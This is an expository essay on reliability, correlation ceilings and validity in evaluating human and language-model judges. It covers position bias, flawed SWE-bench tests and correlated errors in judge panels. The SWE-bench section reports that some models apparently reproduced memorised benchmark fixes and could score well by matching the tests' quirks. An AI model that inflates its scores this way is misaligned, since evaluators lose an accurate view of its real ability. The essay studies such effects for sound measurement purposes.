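A predictor can also learn a judge's scoring habits from one set of items and apply them to another. In Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays, reliability was 0.91 when the same language model scored an essay again and 0.72 when a different model did. The square roots are 0.95 and 0.85. A program trained on one model's scores could learn that model's habits and reach a correlation of 0.90 with its scores on new essays. That would not break the 0.95 ceiling, which allows for those habits because they repeat and so are part of the model's expected score.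 But dividing 0.90 by 0.85 would give a corrected value of 1.06, because the same habits count as error in the 0.72 reliability.

Related errors can also make a predictor look worse. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* shows that measurement error can inflate or deflate a correlation, and that Spearman's correction is right only for simple additive errors that are unrelated to each other. Otherwise the correction needs a further term for the correlation between the errors, which an evaluator with a single set of scores cannot calculate. The phrase counter's corrected correlation with the target, 0.67, depends on the assumption that the counter's values are unrelated to the rater's mistakes. Without that assumption, the other two correlations are consistent with any value from −0.44 to 0.97.

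### When the expected score is not the target

A corrected correlation describes how well the predictor tracks the expected score. In the running example, the expected score is also the target, but the two would differ if the raters all overrated long replies. A predictor that tracked true condescension perfectly would then fall short of the ceiling because it would not reproduce the raters' mistake.

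The expected score can also differ from the target without any bias towards length or style. In 1945 the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen found that making a test more reliable can make it less valid, a result known as the attenuation paradox. Higher reliability raises the ceiling on the correlation, but the correlation itself can still fall if the change also makes the expected score match the target less closely.

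Suppose a checklist has ten yes/no items that all ask, in different words, whether a reply crosses the line into condescension. True condescension follows a bell curve, and the line is in the middle. If the answers are noisy, a reply just over the line might get six yeses and a blatant one nine, so the total partly reflects how condescending the reply is. When the noise in each answer has the same variance as true condescension, the total has a reliability of 0.83 and a correlation of 0.89 with true condescension. Without the noise, every reply scores either 0 or 10 and gets the same score every time. Reliability rises to 1, but the correlation falls to 0.80 because the checklist can no longer separate mild cases from severe ones.

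Psychometricians did not agree on what to do about this. Engelhard recounts in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* that Gulliksen left his discovery out of the textbook he published in 1950. Ledyard Tucker found it amazing that items with such low reliability gave the best measurement, but thought it safer in practice for reliability to be too high than too low. Frederic Lord proposed a curved measure of the relationship, and Lloyd Humphreys rejected true-score theory altogether. An evaluator who replaces a vague 0–10 judgement with a few sharp yes/no questions will often improve agreement, but the improvement may come from discarding the differences of degree that she wanted to measure.

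### When the reliability figure is wrong

Every correction divides by an estimated reliability, so an estimate that is too low makes the corrected correlation too high. If the estimate is too high, the corrected correlation stays too low, and the evaluator will mistake the judges' noise for error in a good predictor.

Using the wrong kind of reliability can push a corrected correlation above 1 even when the arithmetic is right. In Zhu's study of short science answers, a judge that made no errors would have received a KR-20 of 0.52. Taking that as the reliability would put the ceiling at 0.72. A program that counted the claims correctly would correlate at 1.0 with the judge's error-free scores, and the correction would raise this to 1.39.

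Cumlin compared common estimates of reliability with the measured correlation between two separate groups of raters. One method, used in earlier speech studies, correlates the average from a random half of the ratings with the average from all of them. This inflates the correlation because the full set contains the half. On one speech dataset, the method gave a reliability of 0.716, while separate groups of raters correlated at only 0.297. These figures imply ceilings of 0.85 and 0.54. On the film ratings, an intraclass correlation that assumes equal numbers of ratings per film gave 0.898, while the actual correlation between groups was 0.728.

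Splitting the ratings into two halves avoids the overlap. The evaluator correlates the halves, uses the Spearman–Brown formula to scale the result up to the full number of ratings, and takes the square root. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* warns that this estimate is biased in finite samples and can perform poorly when the halves barely correlate. Its author's laboratory used the method on hundreds of images with about 50 repetitions each, far more than most evaluators can collect.

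Schumacker reads a corrected correlation above 1 as a sign that the errors are not random, and advises reporting it as 1.0. Chance or a reliability estimate that is too low can also cause it. A perfect predictor's true correlation equals the ceiling, so in about half of all samples the observed correlation will be slightly above it. A corrected value of 1.03 from a small sample is probably noise, but 1.4 suggests that the predictor shares the judge's errors or that the reliability estimate is badly wrong, and reporting it as 1.0 hides that warning.

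### The dispute over job-performance ratings

Researchers who study which hiring tests predict job performance usually measure performance with supervisors' ratings. In a 1996 meta-analysis, Chockalingam Viswesvaran, Deniz Ones and Frank Schmidt combined 40 estimates and found that one supervisor's rating has a reliability of 0.52. A test's correlation with that rating then has a ceiling of 0.72, and correcting for noise in the ratings multiplies every correlation by 1.39. For tests of general mental ability, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.51.

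In 2014 James LeBreton and colleagues argued that 0.52 was too low, which would make the corrected correlations too high. Shen, Cucina and colleagues replied in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings, the Best Estimate Is Still .52* that other estimates were similar, ranging from 0.45 to 0.60. They added that the choice doesn't affect which test an employer should prefer. Every test is checked against the same kind of rating, so the correction multiplies all the correlations by the same number and doesn't change their order. With a reliability of 0.80, the corrected correlation for mental ability would be 0.41 instead of 0.51, but work samples and mental ability would still be near the top of the list, with handwriting analysis and age at the bottom.

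This defence works for ranking tests against one kind of rating. It doesn't help someone who wants to know how large a correlation is, or who compares a test checked against supervisors' ratings with one checked against colleagues' ratings. Colleagues' ratings are less reliable, and Shen et al. put the ceiling for them at 0.65. The ranking of the tests can also change when researchers correct for range restriction, because the size of that correction differs between tests.

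A deeper disagreement is about what counts as error. Two supervisors may see different sides of the same employee, and each may judge that side accurately. Treating their disagreement as noise would then discard real information about performance and make the correction too large. Shen and colleagues answer that an organisation chooses tests for its own benefit, so it should care about what different supervisors would agree on. That is a reasonable choice of target, but the 0.52 depends on it.

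Richardson and Norgate (2015) are more sceptical of such corrections in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*. Hundreds of studies before the 1970s found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3 between ability tests and job performance. Later meta-analyses corrected for unreliable ratings and restricted range, which roughly doubled the figure to 0.5. Only a minority of the original studies reported how reliable their ratings were, and much of the correction therefore relied on values from elsewhere.

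They also question whether supervisors' ratings measure performance, since employees' height and facial attractiveness influence the ratings. Their most striking evidence is a study of salespeople in which general cognitive ability correlated at 0.40 with supervisors' ratings and at 0.04 with actual sales. Sales figures are noisy too, because they depend on territory and luck, but they would need a reliability of only 0.01 for noise alone to shrink a correlation of 0.40 to 0.04. The supervisors were much more likely rating something other than sales. Some of that could be real performance, such as helping colleagues, and some could be an impression of cleverness. Correcting for unreliability doesn't separate these, because two supervisors may agree on either.

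### Doing better than a typical rater

The agreement between two human raters is too low a ceiling for a model, though researchers often use it as one. In the running example, the two raters correlate at only 0.40 because both sets of scores contain noise, while a perfect predictor would correlate at 0.63 with either of them.

Mistaking the agreement between annotators for a ceiling on model performance can be expensive. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) describes researchers who paid people to label a new word-similarity dataset because they thought models had reached the limit on the existing ones. The belief persisted even though an earlier review by Mayla Boguslav and Kevin Cohen had found 20 systems that agreed with human annotators better than the annotators agreed with each other.

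Richie and colleagues tested the belief with simulations. Two simulated annotators gave yes/no labels to items that differed in a single number, and were more likely to answer yes when the number was higher. Each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. A simple statistical model, trained on the pooled labels, then predicted labels for the test items. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators agreed at an average kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at 0.35. The F1 score, which combines the share of yes labels that are right with the share of real yeses found, was 0.58 between the annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators. The model did better because it always gave the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one. Its kappa stayed below the real ceiling of about 0.40, the square root of 0.16.

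They then tested 54 combinations of harder conditions. Some annotators were stricter than others, some were more consistent, some used information that the model never saw, and some versions of the model gave noisy answers. In 46 combinations, the model still agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. Differences in strictness increased its lead, because it learned a threshold between the two annotators' own. In all eight combinations where it lost, the model was missing information that the annotators used, and in seven its answers were also noisy.

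These simple simulations show what can happen, not how often it happens. Across repetitions of the first simulation, the model tended to score higher when the annotators agreed more, with a correlation of 0.48. Low agreement between annotators is therefore still a reason to expect a low score, even though it doesn't limit the score.

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) separates three figures that researchers tend to confuse: the ceiling for a perfect predictor, the result for a scorer exactly as noisy as one human rater, and the agreement between two raters. The second equals the square root of the product of two reliabilities, that of one rater and that of the averaged scores. The paper reports all three figures as weighted kappas, which are close to correlations when the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread.

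Uto calculated all three for two public collections of essays with two raters each. ASAP contains student essays on eight topics, and ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners, scored on six traits such as grammar and vocabulary. The table shows averages over ASAP's topics and ELLIPSE's traits. BERT is an older language model that researchers often adapt for scoring.

| Weighted kappa | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
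|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for a perfect predictor | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Scorer as noisy as one rater | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Agreement between two raters | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Scorer based on BERT | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published scorer | 0.817 | 0.685 |

On ELLIPSE, the ceiling is 0.816, and the stronger scorer is still 0.13 below it. Taking the raters' agreement of 0.501 as the limit would wrongly suggest that even the BERT scorer had no room to improve. The stronger scorer agrees with the averaged scores better than a single extra rater would, so it might reasonably replace one of the two raters. The comparison is approximate, because the stronger scorers' developers used slightly different scores or divided the essays differently. Uto also warns that his ceilings are too high for an ideal model if raters share biases, since averaging two raters leaves those biases in place.

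Some studies now report both human baselines. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, asked 304 people how strongly they associated physical attributes, such as a defined jawline, with women, men and non-binary people. They put the same questions to 16 language models. They measured what a typical person achieves by correlating each rater with the average of the others, and calculated the highest correlation a model could reach as the square root of the averaged ratings' reliability.

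The two baselines are furthest apart when a panel is large and its members are noisy. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used recordings of 140 English speeches, nearly all by learners, that about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency. A single rater's reliability was only 0.371, but the whole panel's average had a reliability of 0.979, which puts the ceiling at 0.99. Individual raters' correlations with the panel's average had a mean of 0.62 and a median of 0.73.

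Uehara, of Aflo Technologies, built a scorer from speech timings, such as the share of time a speaker spends silent, and one fluency score from a language model. He set the direction of each timing measure from earlier research and never fitted the scorer to the human ratings, so it could not learn the raters' errors. On the 130 learner speeches with usable audio, it correlated at 0.818 with the panel and did better than 81% of the individual raters, though the best rater reached 0.88. The "single-human ceiling" in the title is the performance of a typical rater, which several panel members exceeded.

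With a ceiling of 0.99, nearly all of the gap between 0.818 and a perfect correlation comes from the scorer rather than from noise in the ratings. If Uehara had checked the same scorer against one typical rater instead of 80, Spearman's formula suggests he would have seen a correlation of about 0.50.

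## Judges who agree and are wrong

In the condescension example so far, each rater's errors have been independent of the others', so averaging enough raters would recover the target. Real judges also share some errors. Human raters may have had the same training, and language models learn from much of the same text. Shared errors make judges agree more, so they raise reliability just as accuracy would.

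### Shared error in the example

Suppose every rater judges long replies to be more condescending than they are, and length has nothing to do with real condescension. The score now has three parts:

J = T + B + E

B is the shared error, which is the same for every rater who scores a given reply, and E is the private error. Suppose the error variance of 1.5 is made up of 0.5 from B and 1 from E. If the three parts of J are unrelated, its variance is still 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5.

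Two raters now share both T and B, so the covariance of their scores rises from 1 to 1.5. A single rater's reliability is this covariance divided by the variance of one rater's scores, 2.5, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.60. Each rater's correlation with the target does not change, because the target still accounts for 1 of the 2.5 units of variance.

| | All error private | Part of the error shared |
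|---|---|---|
| Variance of the target, T | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the shared error, B | 0 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the private error, E | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reliability of one rater | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| One rater's correlation with the target | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Correlation of the average of very many raters with the target | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The last row falls because averaging removes E but leaves T + B, which has a variance of 1.5 and correlates with T at 1/√1.5, or 0.82.

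Validity is how well the scores track the target, as opposed to how well they repeat. The equation behind the correlation ceiling shows how the two are related. It holds for anything unrelated to the rater's private error, including the target itself, so with S again standing for the expected score:

corr(T, J) = corr(T, S) × √reliability

One rater's correlation with the target is 1 × 0.63 when all the error is private, and 0.82 × 0.77, also 0.63, when part of it is shared. The evaluator can estimate the second factor by getting a second rater, but she can't estimate the first from the scores. If she assumes it is 1 when part of the error is shared, she will think that one rater correlates with the target at 0.77. Reliability therefore sets an upper limit on validity but no lower limit. Raters who all scored only length, with no noise, would have a reliability of 1 and a validity of 0.

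Shared error also distorts the choice of a predictor. Suppose the evaluator tries a second program that counts words, so it measures B exactly but doesn't measure T at all. The table compares it with the phrase counter, assuming the phrase counts are unrelated to length.

| Predictor | Correlation with one rater | Correlation with the average of very many raters | Correlation with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
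| Word counter | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Phrase counter | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Perfect measure of the target | 0.63 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Perfect measure of T + B | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The word counter's 0.58 is the standard deviation of B divided by that of T + B, or √(0.5/1.5). The word counter contains no information about condescension, but it scores higher than the phrase counter whether the evaluator checks the programs against one rater or thousands. Spearman's correction does not help, because dividing the first column by √0.60 just gives the second. Because the raters share a dislike of long replies, a perfect measure of condescension would score lower than a program that had also learned that dislike.

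Collecting more scores of the same kind cannot reveal an error that the raters share. The evaluator needs either gold labels or an experiment that changes something irrelevant to the target. For instance, she could pad some replies with harmless detail and see whether the raters' scores go up.

### An audit of 21 language-model judges

The order in which a judge sees two answers does not affect their quality, so if swapping them changes the verdict, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. An evaluator can run this check without gold labels. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran it on 21 models from nine providers, and also tested the models' repeatability and agreement with human labels. The audit produced about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs, all at temperature 0.

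They used three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons judged by human experts, JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table shows four of the 17 judges whose repeatability they measured. A flip is a pair on which the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

| Judge | Test–retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench |
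|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench and had the largest position bias of all 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash was second on both measures. On JudgeBench, Qwen's test–retest reliability was 0.979, so random variation cannot explain why swapping the order of the answers changed more than a third of its verdicts. Minimax M2.7's verdicts also changed often, but it was the least repeatable judge and the changes were in opposite directions and mostly cancelled out, which suggests that many of them were noise.

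Qwen's reported position bias is about equal to its flip rate, which is higher than the paper's definition allows for a judge that always picks a winner. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favour the first answer, counted over both orders. A pair that doesn't flip gives one win to each position, so without ties the bias can be at most half the flip rate. Either ties entered the calculation or the figure uses a different scale. The flip rates support the same conclusion without this problem.

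Rerunning Qwen on the same pairs in the same order would not remove its position bias. Running each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the bias. Norman and colleagues recommend doing this before deploying a judge, and checking for position bias whenever test–retest reliability is above 0.95.

They also looked for the bias from the invented example, a preference for longer answers. For every judge, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in the answers' lengths was below 0.011. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, so none of these is distinguishable from zero. Research from 2023 had reported much larger effects of length. The new result is encouraging, but it comes from a single scoring instruction, and a raw correlation can miss the bias. If the longer answers in MT-Bench tended to be slightly worse, a judge that favoured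 length could still show a correlation near zero.

A judge's validity also depends on what the labels measure. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct. Some of this change in rank means little, because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so a small difference can move a judge several places. But Llama's kappa also fell from 0.465 to 0.283, while that of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.489 to 0.875. An evaluator would therefore learn little about how well a judge identifies correct answers from how well it predicts people's preferences.

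### How 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.51

The best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. For all 21 judges, kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points lower than the plain agreement rate. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which only kappa corrects for.

Chance agreement explains only 8 to 15 of the 34 points. A comparison on MT-Bench can end in a win for either answer or a tie, and Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third. Correcting 0.849 for that gives (0.849 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or 0.77. If we ignore ties and set chance agreement at one half, the result is 0.70.

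The rest probably comes from ties. The 84.9% covers only the comparisons in which people picked a winner, while the kappa appears to cover all of them. If people called 155 of 1,000 comparisons ties and the judge called none, the judge would agree with them on 717, which is 84.9% of the other 845. Observed agreement would be 0.717, chance agreement would be half of 0.845, or 0.42, and kappa would be 0.51. The real share of ties may be different, but a modest share could produce the whole gap.

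RewardBench provides a check because every pair has one preferred answer, so there are no human ties to leave out. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 95.6% of the benchmark's labels. Correcting for 50% chance agreement gives 0.91, close to the reported kappa of 0.898, so chance explains most of the small gap between raw agreement and kappa. If chance were also the main cause of the gap on MT-Bench, that gap should be no larger for judges of similar accuracy, because guessing succeeds less often with three balanced labels than with two.

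Reporting kappa beside plain agreement is still good practice. But much of the shortfall in Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.511 probably comes from comparisons in which people saw no difference and the judge named a winner, or the reverse. The score doesn't mean that the judge was guessing on a large share of the comparisons with a clear winner.

### Tests that reject correct code

A judge can also be a test program. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, a language model has to change the code of an open-source Python project to fix a reported problem. Hidden tests, taken from the fix that the project's developers wrote, then check whether the change works. Some tests in an earlier version of the benchmark could fail because of how the computer was set up, but in a fixed environment a test program normally gives the same verdict on the same code every time, so its reliability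 is close to 1.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of them.

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. For one task, they imported a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working fix with a differently named function failed.
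- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them, and bad tests are one reason for failure. Across the whole benchmark, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, have bad tests. The number could be higher because nobody audited the remaining tasks. A model that could pass none of the 82 would score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, and progress had slowed.

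Rerunning the tests would not have revealed these faults, and human review had not prevented them. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove faults of this kind.

The same flaws can favour one model over another. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an edit_only parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the Django web framework had added this parameter around version 4.1. All three models that OpenAI tested for such knowledge could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes, probably because these were in their training data. Like the word counter, a model that can reproduce such details can score well by matching the judge's peculiarities.

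Auditing failed tasks also tends to find only one kind of error. Tests that are too lenient pass bad code, so their tasks look solved and never enter the sample. OpenAI initially recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in place of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, in which an automated filter selected 286 for closer review. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem human reviewers cited most often was that an incomplete fix could pass the tests. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

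The auditors are also judges, and they can make mistakes. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, while AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200. Either audit is a better guide than the original tests, but neither is free of errors.

### Biases in ratings of classroom teaching

A predictor trained on human raters' scores can reproduce the raters' errors. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examined ratings of mathematics lessons in about 300 American classrooms of nine- to eleven-year-olds. The 63 human raters had backgrounds in mathematics, had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to keep their standards aligned. They watched videos and scored 13 aspects of each lesson, such as how well the teacher explained ideas and dealt with pupils' mistakes.

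Hardy compared them with two kinds of language model that worked from transcripts. The first were encoder models, which turn text into numbers that a classifier can use, and these were trained on the human ratings. The second were GPT models with no training for the task, which Wang and Demszky had prompted in 2023 to rate the same lessons.

The usual statistics made the encoders look better than people. The encoders' rank correlations with a randomly chosen human rater ranged from 0.33 to 0.57, compared with 0.19 to 0.47 between human raters, and were higher on all 13 aspects. This result alone is unsurprising given Richie and colleagues' simulations.

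Hardy then asked how much of the variation in the ratings came from lasting differences between teachers, which should persist when a different rater watches a different lesson. For the quality of explanations, the share was 0.15 for human raters and 0.00 for the encoders, even though the encoders' scores correlated at 0.46 with the human scores. He suggests that the encoders had learned speech patterns that accompanied high scores but were not specific to good explanations. Over all 13 aspects, the shares were similar, at 0.114 for human raters and 0.106 for the encoders.

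To test whether human and model ratings measured the same thing, he correlated a human rating of one lesson with a model's rating of a different lesson by the same teacher. Quirks of a single lesson cannot raise this correlation. After Spearman's correction, the correlations were low for the GPT models but mostly reached 1.0 for the encoders, as they did between human raters.

That corrected correlation of 1.0 is weaker evidence than it looks. With reliabilities of about 0.13 and 0.10, as on the item about pupils' mistakes, the correction multiplies the observed correlation and any sampling error in it by nearly nine. Hardy notes that a value of 1.0 can also mean that the errors were not random. Even if the value is right, it shows only that the ratings of very many experts would converge. In the example's notation, they would converge on T + B, so an encoder trained on those ratings would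 learn B as well as T.

Hardy also used a statistical model to estimate how severe each rater was towards Black and White teachers whose teaching was equally good. This revealed racial bias in both human and model ratings, worst in the GPT models, which the ordinary agreement statistics had not shown. On the four aspects of teaching that he studied most closely, the encoders were no more biased than people. On another aspect, where even the human raters barely agreed, every encoder was biased against Black teachers. Fewer than 1% of the training labels for that aspect had the top score, so the encoders may have learned from a small and unrepresentative set of examples.

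The analysis assumes that true teaching quality is unrelated to a teacher's race. It needs an outside assumption like this because a bias shared by every rater looks the same in the ratings as a real difference between groups of teachers.

The study's most practical result has the same limit. Hardy estimated that one school administrator who observed two lessons with help from three encoders would produce ratings as dependable as two administrators who each observed five, cutting observation time by 80%. "Dependable" here means that repeating the process would give similar ratings. An encoder that repeated the raters' biases could make a teacher's rating more dependable without making it fairer. Hardy advises against using the encoders in practice, even with a person checking them.

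### When disagreement is not an error

The classroom raters agreed only weakly despite their training. Some of that disagreement may not be error, as with supervisors who see different sides of an employee. In the condescension example, a reply that explains to a nurse what a fever is may seem condescending to one reader and thorough to another, and we can't tell from the evaluator's question who is correct.

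Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. The usual way to check a language-model judge is to have several people choose one answer each, treat the majority answer as the gold label, and count how often the judge matches it. Guerdan and colleagues compare this forced choice with a response set, in which the rater marks every reasonable answer.

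Forcing a yes-or-no answer can lead an evaluator to pick the worse of two judges. Suppose that 30 of 100 replies are clearly condescending, 40 are clearly not, and 30 could reasonably be called either. People say "no" to the borderline replies when they have to choose. The first judge recognises all three groups correctly but says "yes" to the borderline replies when it has to choose, so it matches people on 70 replies. The second judge says "no" to the borderline replies and gets 15 of the 70 clear ones wrong, so it matches people on 85. The evaluator would choose the second judge. But if she accepted either answer on the borderline replies, the first judge would be right on all 100 and the second on 85.

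She cannot repair this afterwards, because the forced choices don't contain the information she needs. Suppose that 30% of raters think only "yes" is reasonable for one reply and 70% think only "no" is. For another reply, 20% accept only "yes", 40% accept only "no", and 40% accept both but choose "yes" a quarter of the time. Each reply gets 30% "yes" votes, but 30% of raters would accept "yes" for the first and 60% for the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no mistakes, one can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the task has an option for every possible set. For a yes/no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever they find both answers reasonable.

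In their simulations, forced choice did little harm when people and judges resolved unclear cases in the same direction. When they resolved them in opposite directions, as in the example with 100 replies, ordinary agreement became an unreliable way to choose a judge. Random mistakes by the human raters affected the choice less, because they lower every candidate's measured agreement. With a "maybe" option, one rating per item led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings per item without it.

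Guerdan and colleagues also compared how well five commercial models decided which online comments to block, using comments that people had rated for toxicity. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one group, and nobody had recorded all the answers each rater would accept. The researchers therefore varied the assumed share of raters in the combined group who would also have accepted "toxic".

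| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet matches people's decisions | Mistral Small matches people's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest agreement with the majority answer in every row, so it was always the judge selected on that measure. It was the right choice if few raters had hidden doubts and a poor one if 30% did, but the ratings alone cannot show which row is correct. The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the work to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the loss on a typical task may be much smaller.

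Using response sets does not establish which disagreements are legitimate. Guerdan and colleagues treat any answer that a careful rater would consistently endorse as reasonable, and count only lapses as error. This works for the reply to the nurse. But a rater who consistently marks Black teachers down would endorse those low scores on a second careful look, and the method would record them as reasonable. Asking raters again can separate lapses from settled opinions, but to decide whether a settled opinion is an error, the evaluator has to define more precisely what she wants to measure.

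## What a panel of judges adds

An evaluator who doesn't trust one judge can ask several and take the majority verdict or the average score. The mathematical case for this goes back to the jury theorem that the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose several judges answer a yes/no question, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

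For example, if each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority of three judges is right 78% of the time and the majority of nine is right 90% of the time. The theorem also shows that a larger panel is less accurate when each judge is right less than half the time. If each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

Independence means that, once we know the right answer, learning that one judge missed it doesn't change the probability that another did. Suppose instead that 20% of the questions contain a trap that fools every judge, and that each judge gets 87.5% of the other questions right. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, but the majority of nine is right only 80% of the time. A larger panel can't do better than 80%, because the traps fool the added judges too.

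### The effective number of judges

We can express the loss from correlated errors as a number of judges. Suppose k judges score each reply, each judge's error has variance v, and any two judges' errors have correlation r.

1. The variance of the sum of the k errors is kv, plus a covariance of rv for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of judges.
2. Averaging divides the sum by k and its variance by k², which leaves v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.
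3. If the errors were independent, the average of m judges would have an error variance of v/m.
4. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Survey researchers use the same formula, which they usually credit to the statistician Leslie Kish, because ten people from one street tell them less than ten people from all over a country.

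In the condescension example where raters share a dislike of long replies, that dislike accounts for 0.5 of each rater's error variance of 1.5, so the correlation r between their errors is 1/3. Nine raters are therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8/3), or about 2.5, independent raters. As the number of raters k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so no panel of these raters can be equivalent to more than 3 independent ones.

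| Raters averaged | Effective number | Correlation with the target | Correlation if all error were private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Very many | 3 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

An evaluator cannot detect this limit from reliability. The average of nine raters has a reliability of 0.93 but correlates with condescension at only 0.79. The evaluator needs gold labels to calculate r.

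For verdicts that are either right or wrong, researchers code each error as 1 and each correct verdict as 0, then correlate the scores between judges. The effective number of judges is then only a rough guide to how often the majority is right. On the questions with traps, r is 0.58 and nine judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, but majority voting still raises accuracy from 70% to 80%.

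### Nine models with about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural language inference, with 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for a pair of events. Each item had been labelled by 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

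| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Forecast if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Putting this into the formula gives 2.18 effective votes for nine judges and a limit of about 2.6, however many similar judges are added. The first five judges already supplied 1.96 effective votes.

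The 94% forecast comes from a simulation in which each judge votes independently but keeps its own error rates for each label and each of three levels of human disagreement. A simpler calculation, based on the nine judges' average accuracy of 67.5%, gives nearly the same figure. If the judges erred independently and split their wrong votes evenly between the other two labels, the right label would win about 94% of the time. But all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would produce less than one such item.

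Some items are harder than others for everyone, which makes judges err together even if they have nothing else in common. Kohli estimated that this explains only 7% of the gap between the forecast and the panel's accuracy on MNLI, or 14% when items are divided more finely, into ten levels of difficulty. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so a sentence that people find easy and every model finds confusing would count as a shared error, not as a hard item. The panel's vote is wrong in both cases, though the distinction matters for explaining why the errors are correlated.

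Choosing models from different companies helped very little. The error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three pairs with the most correlated errors all combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number at about 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

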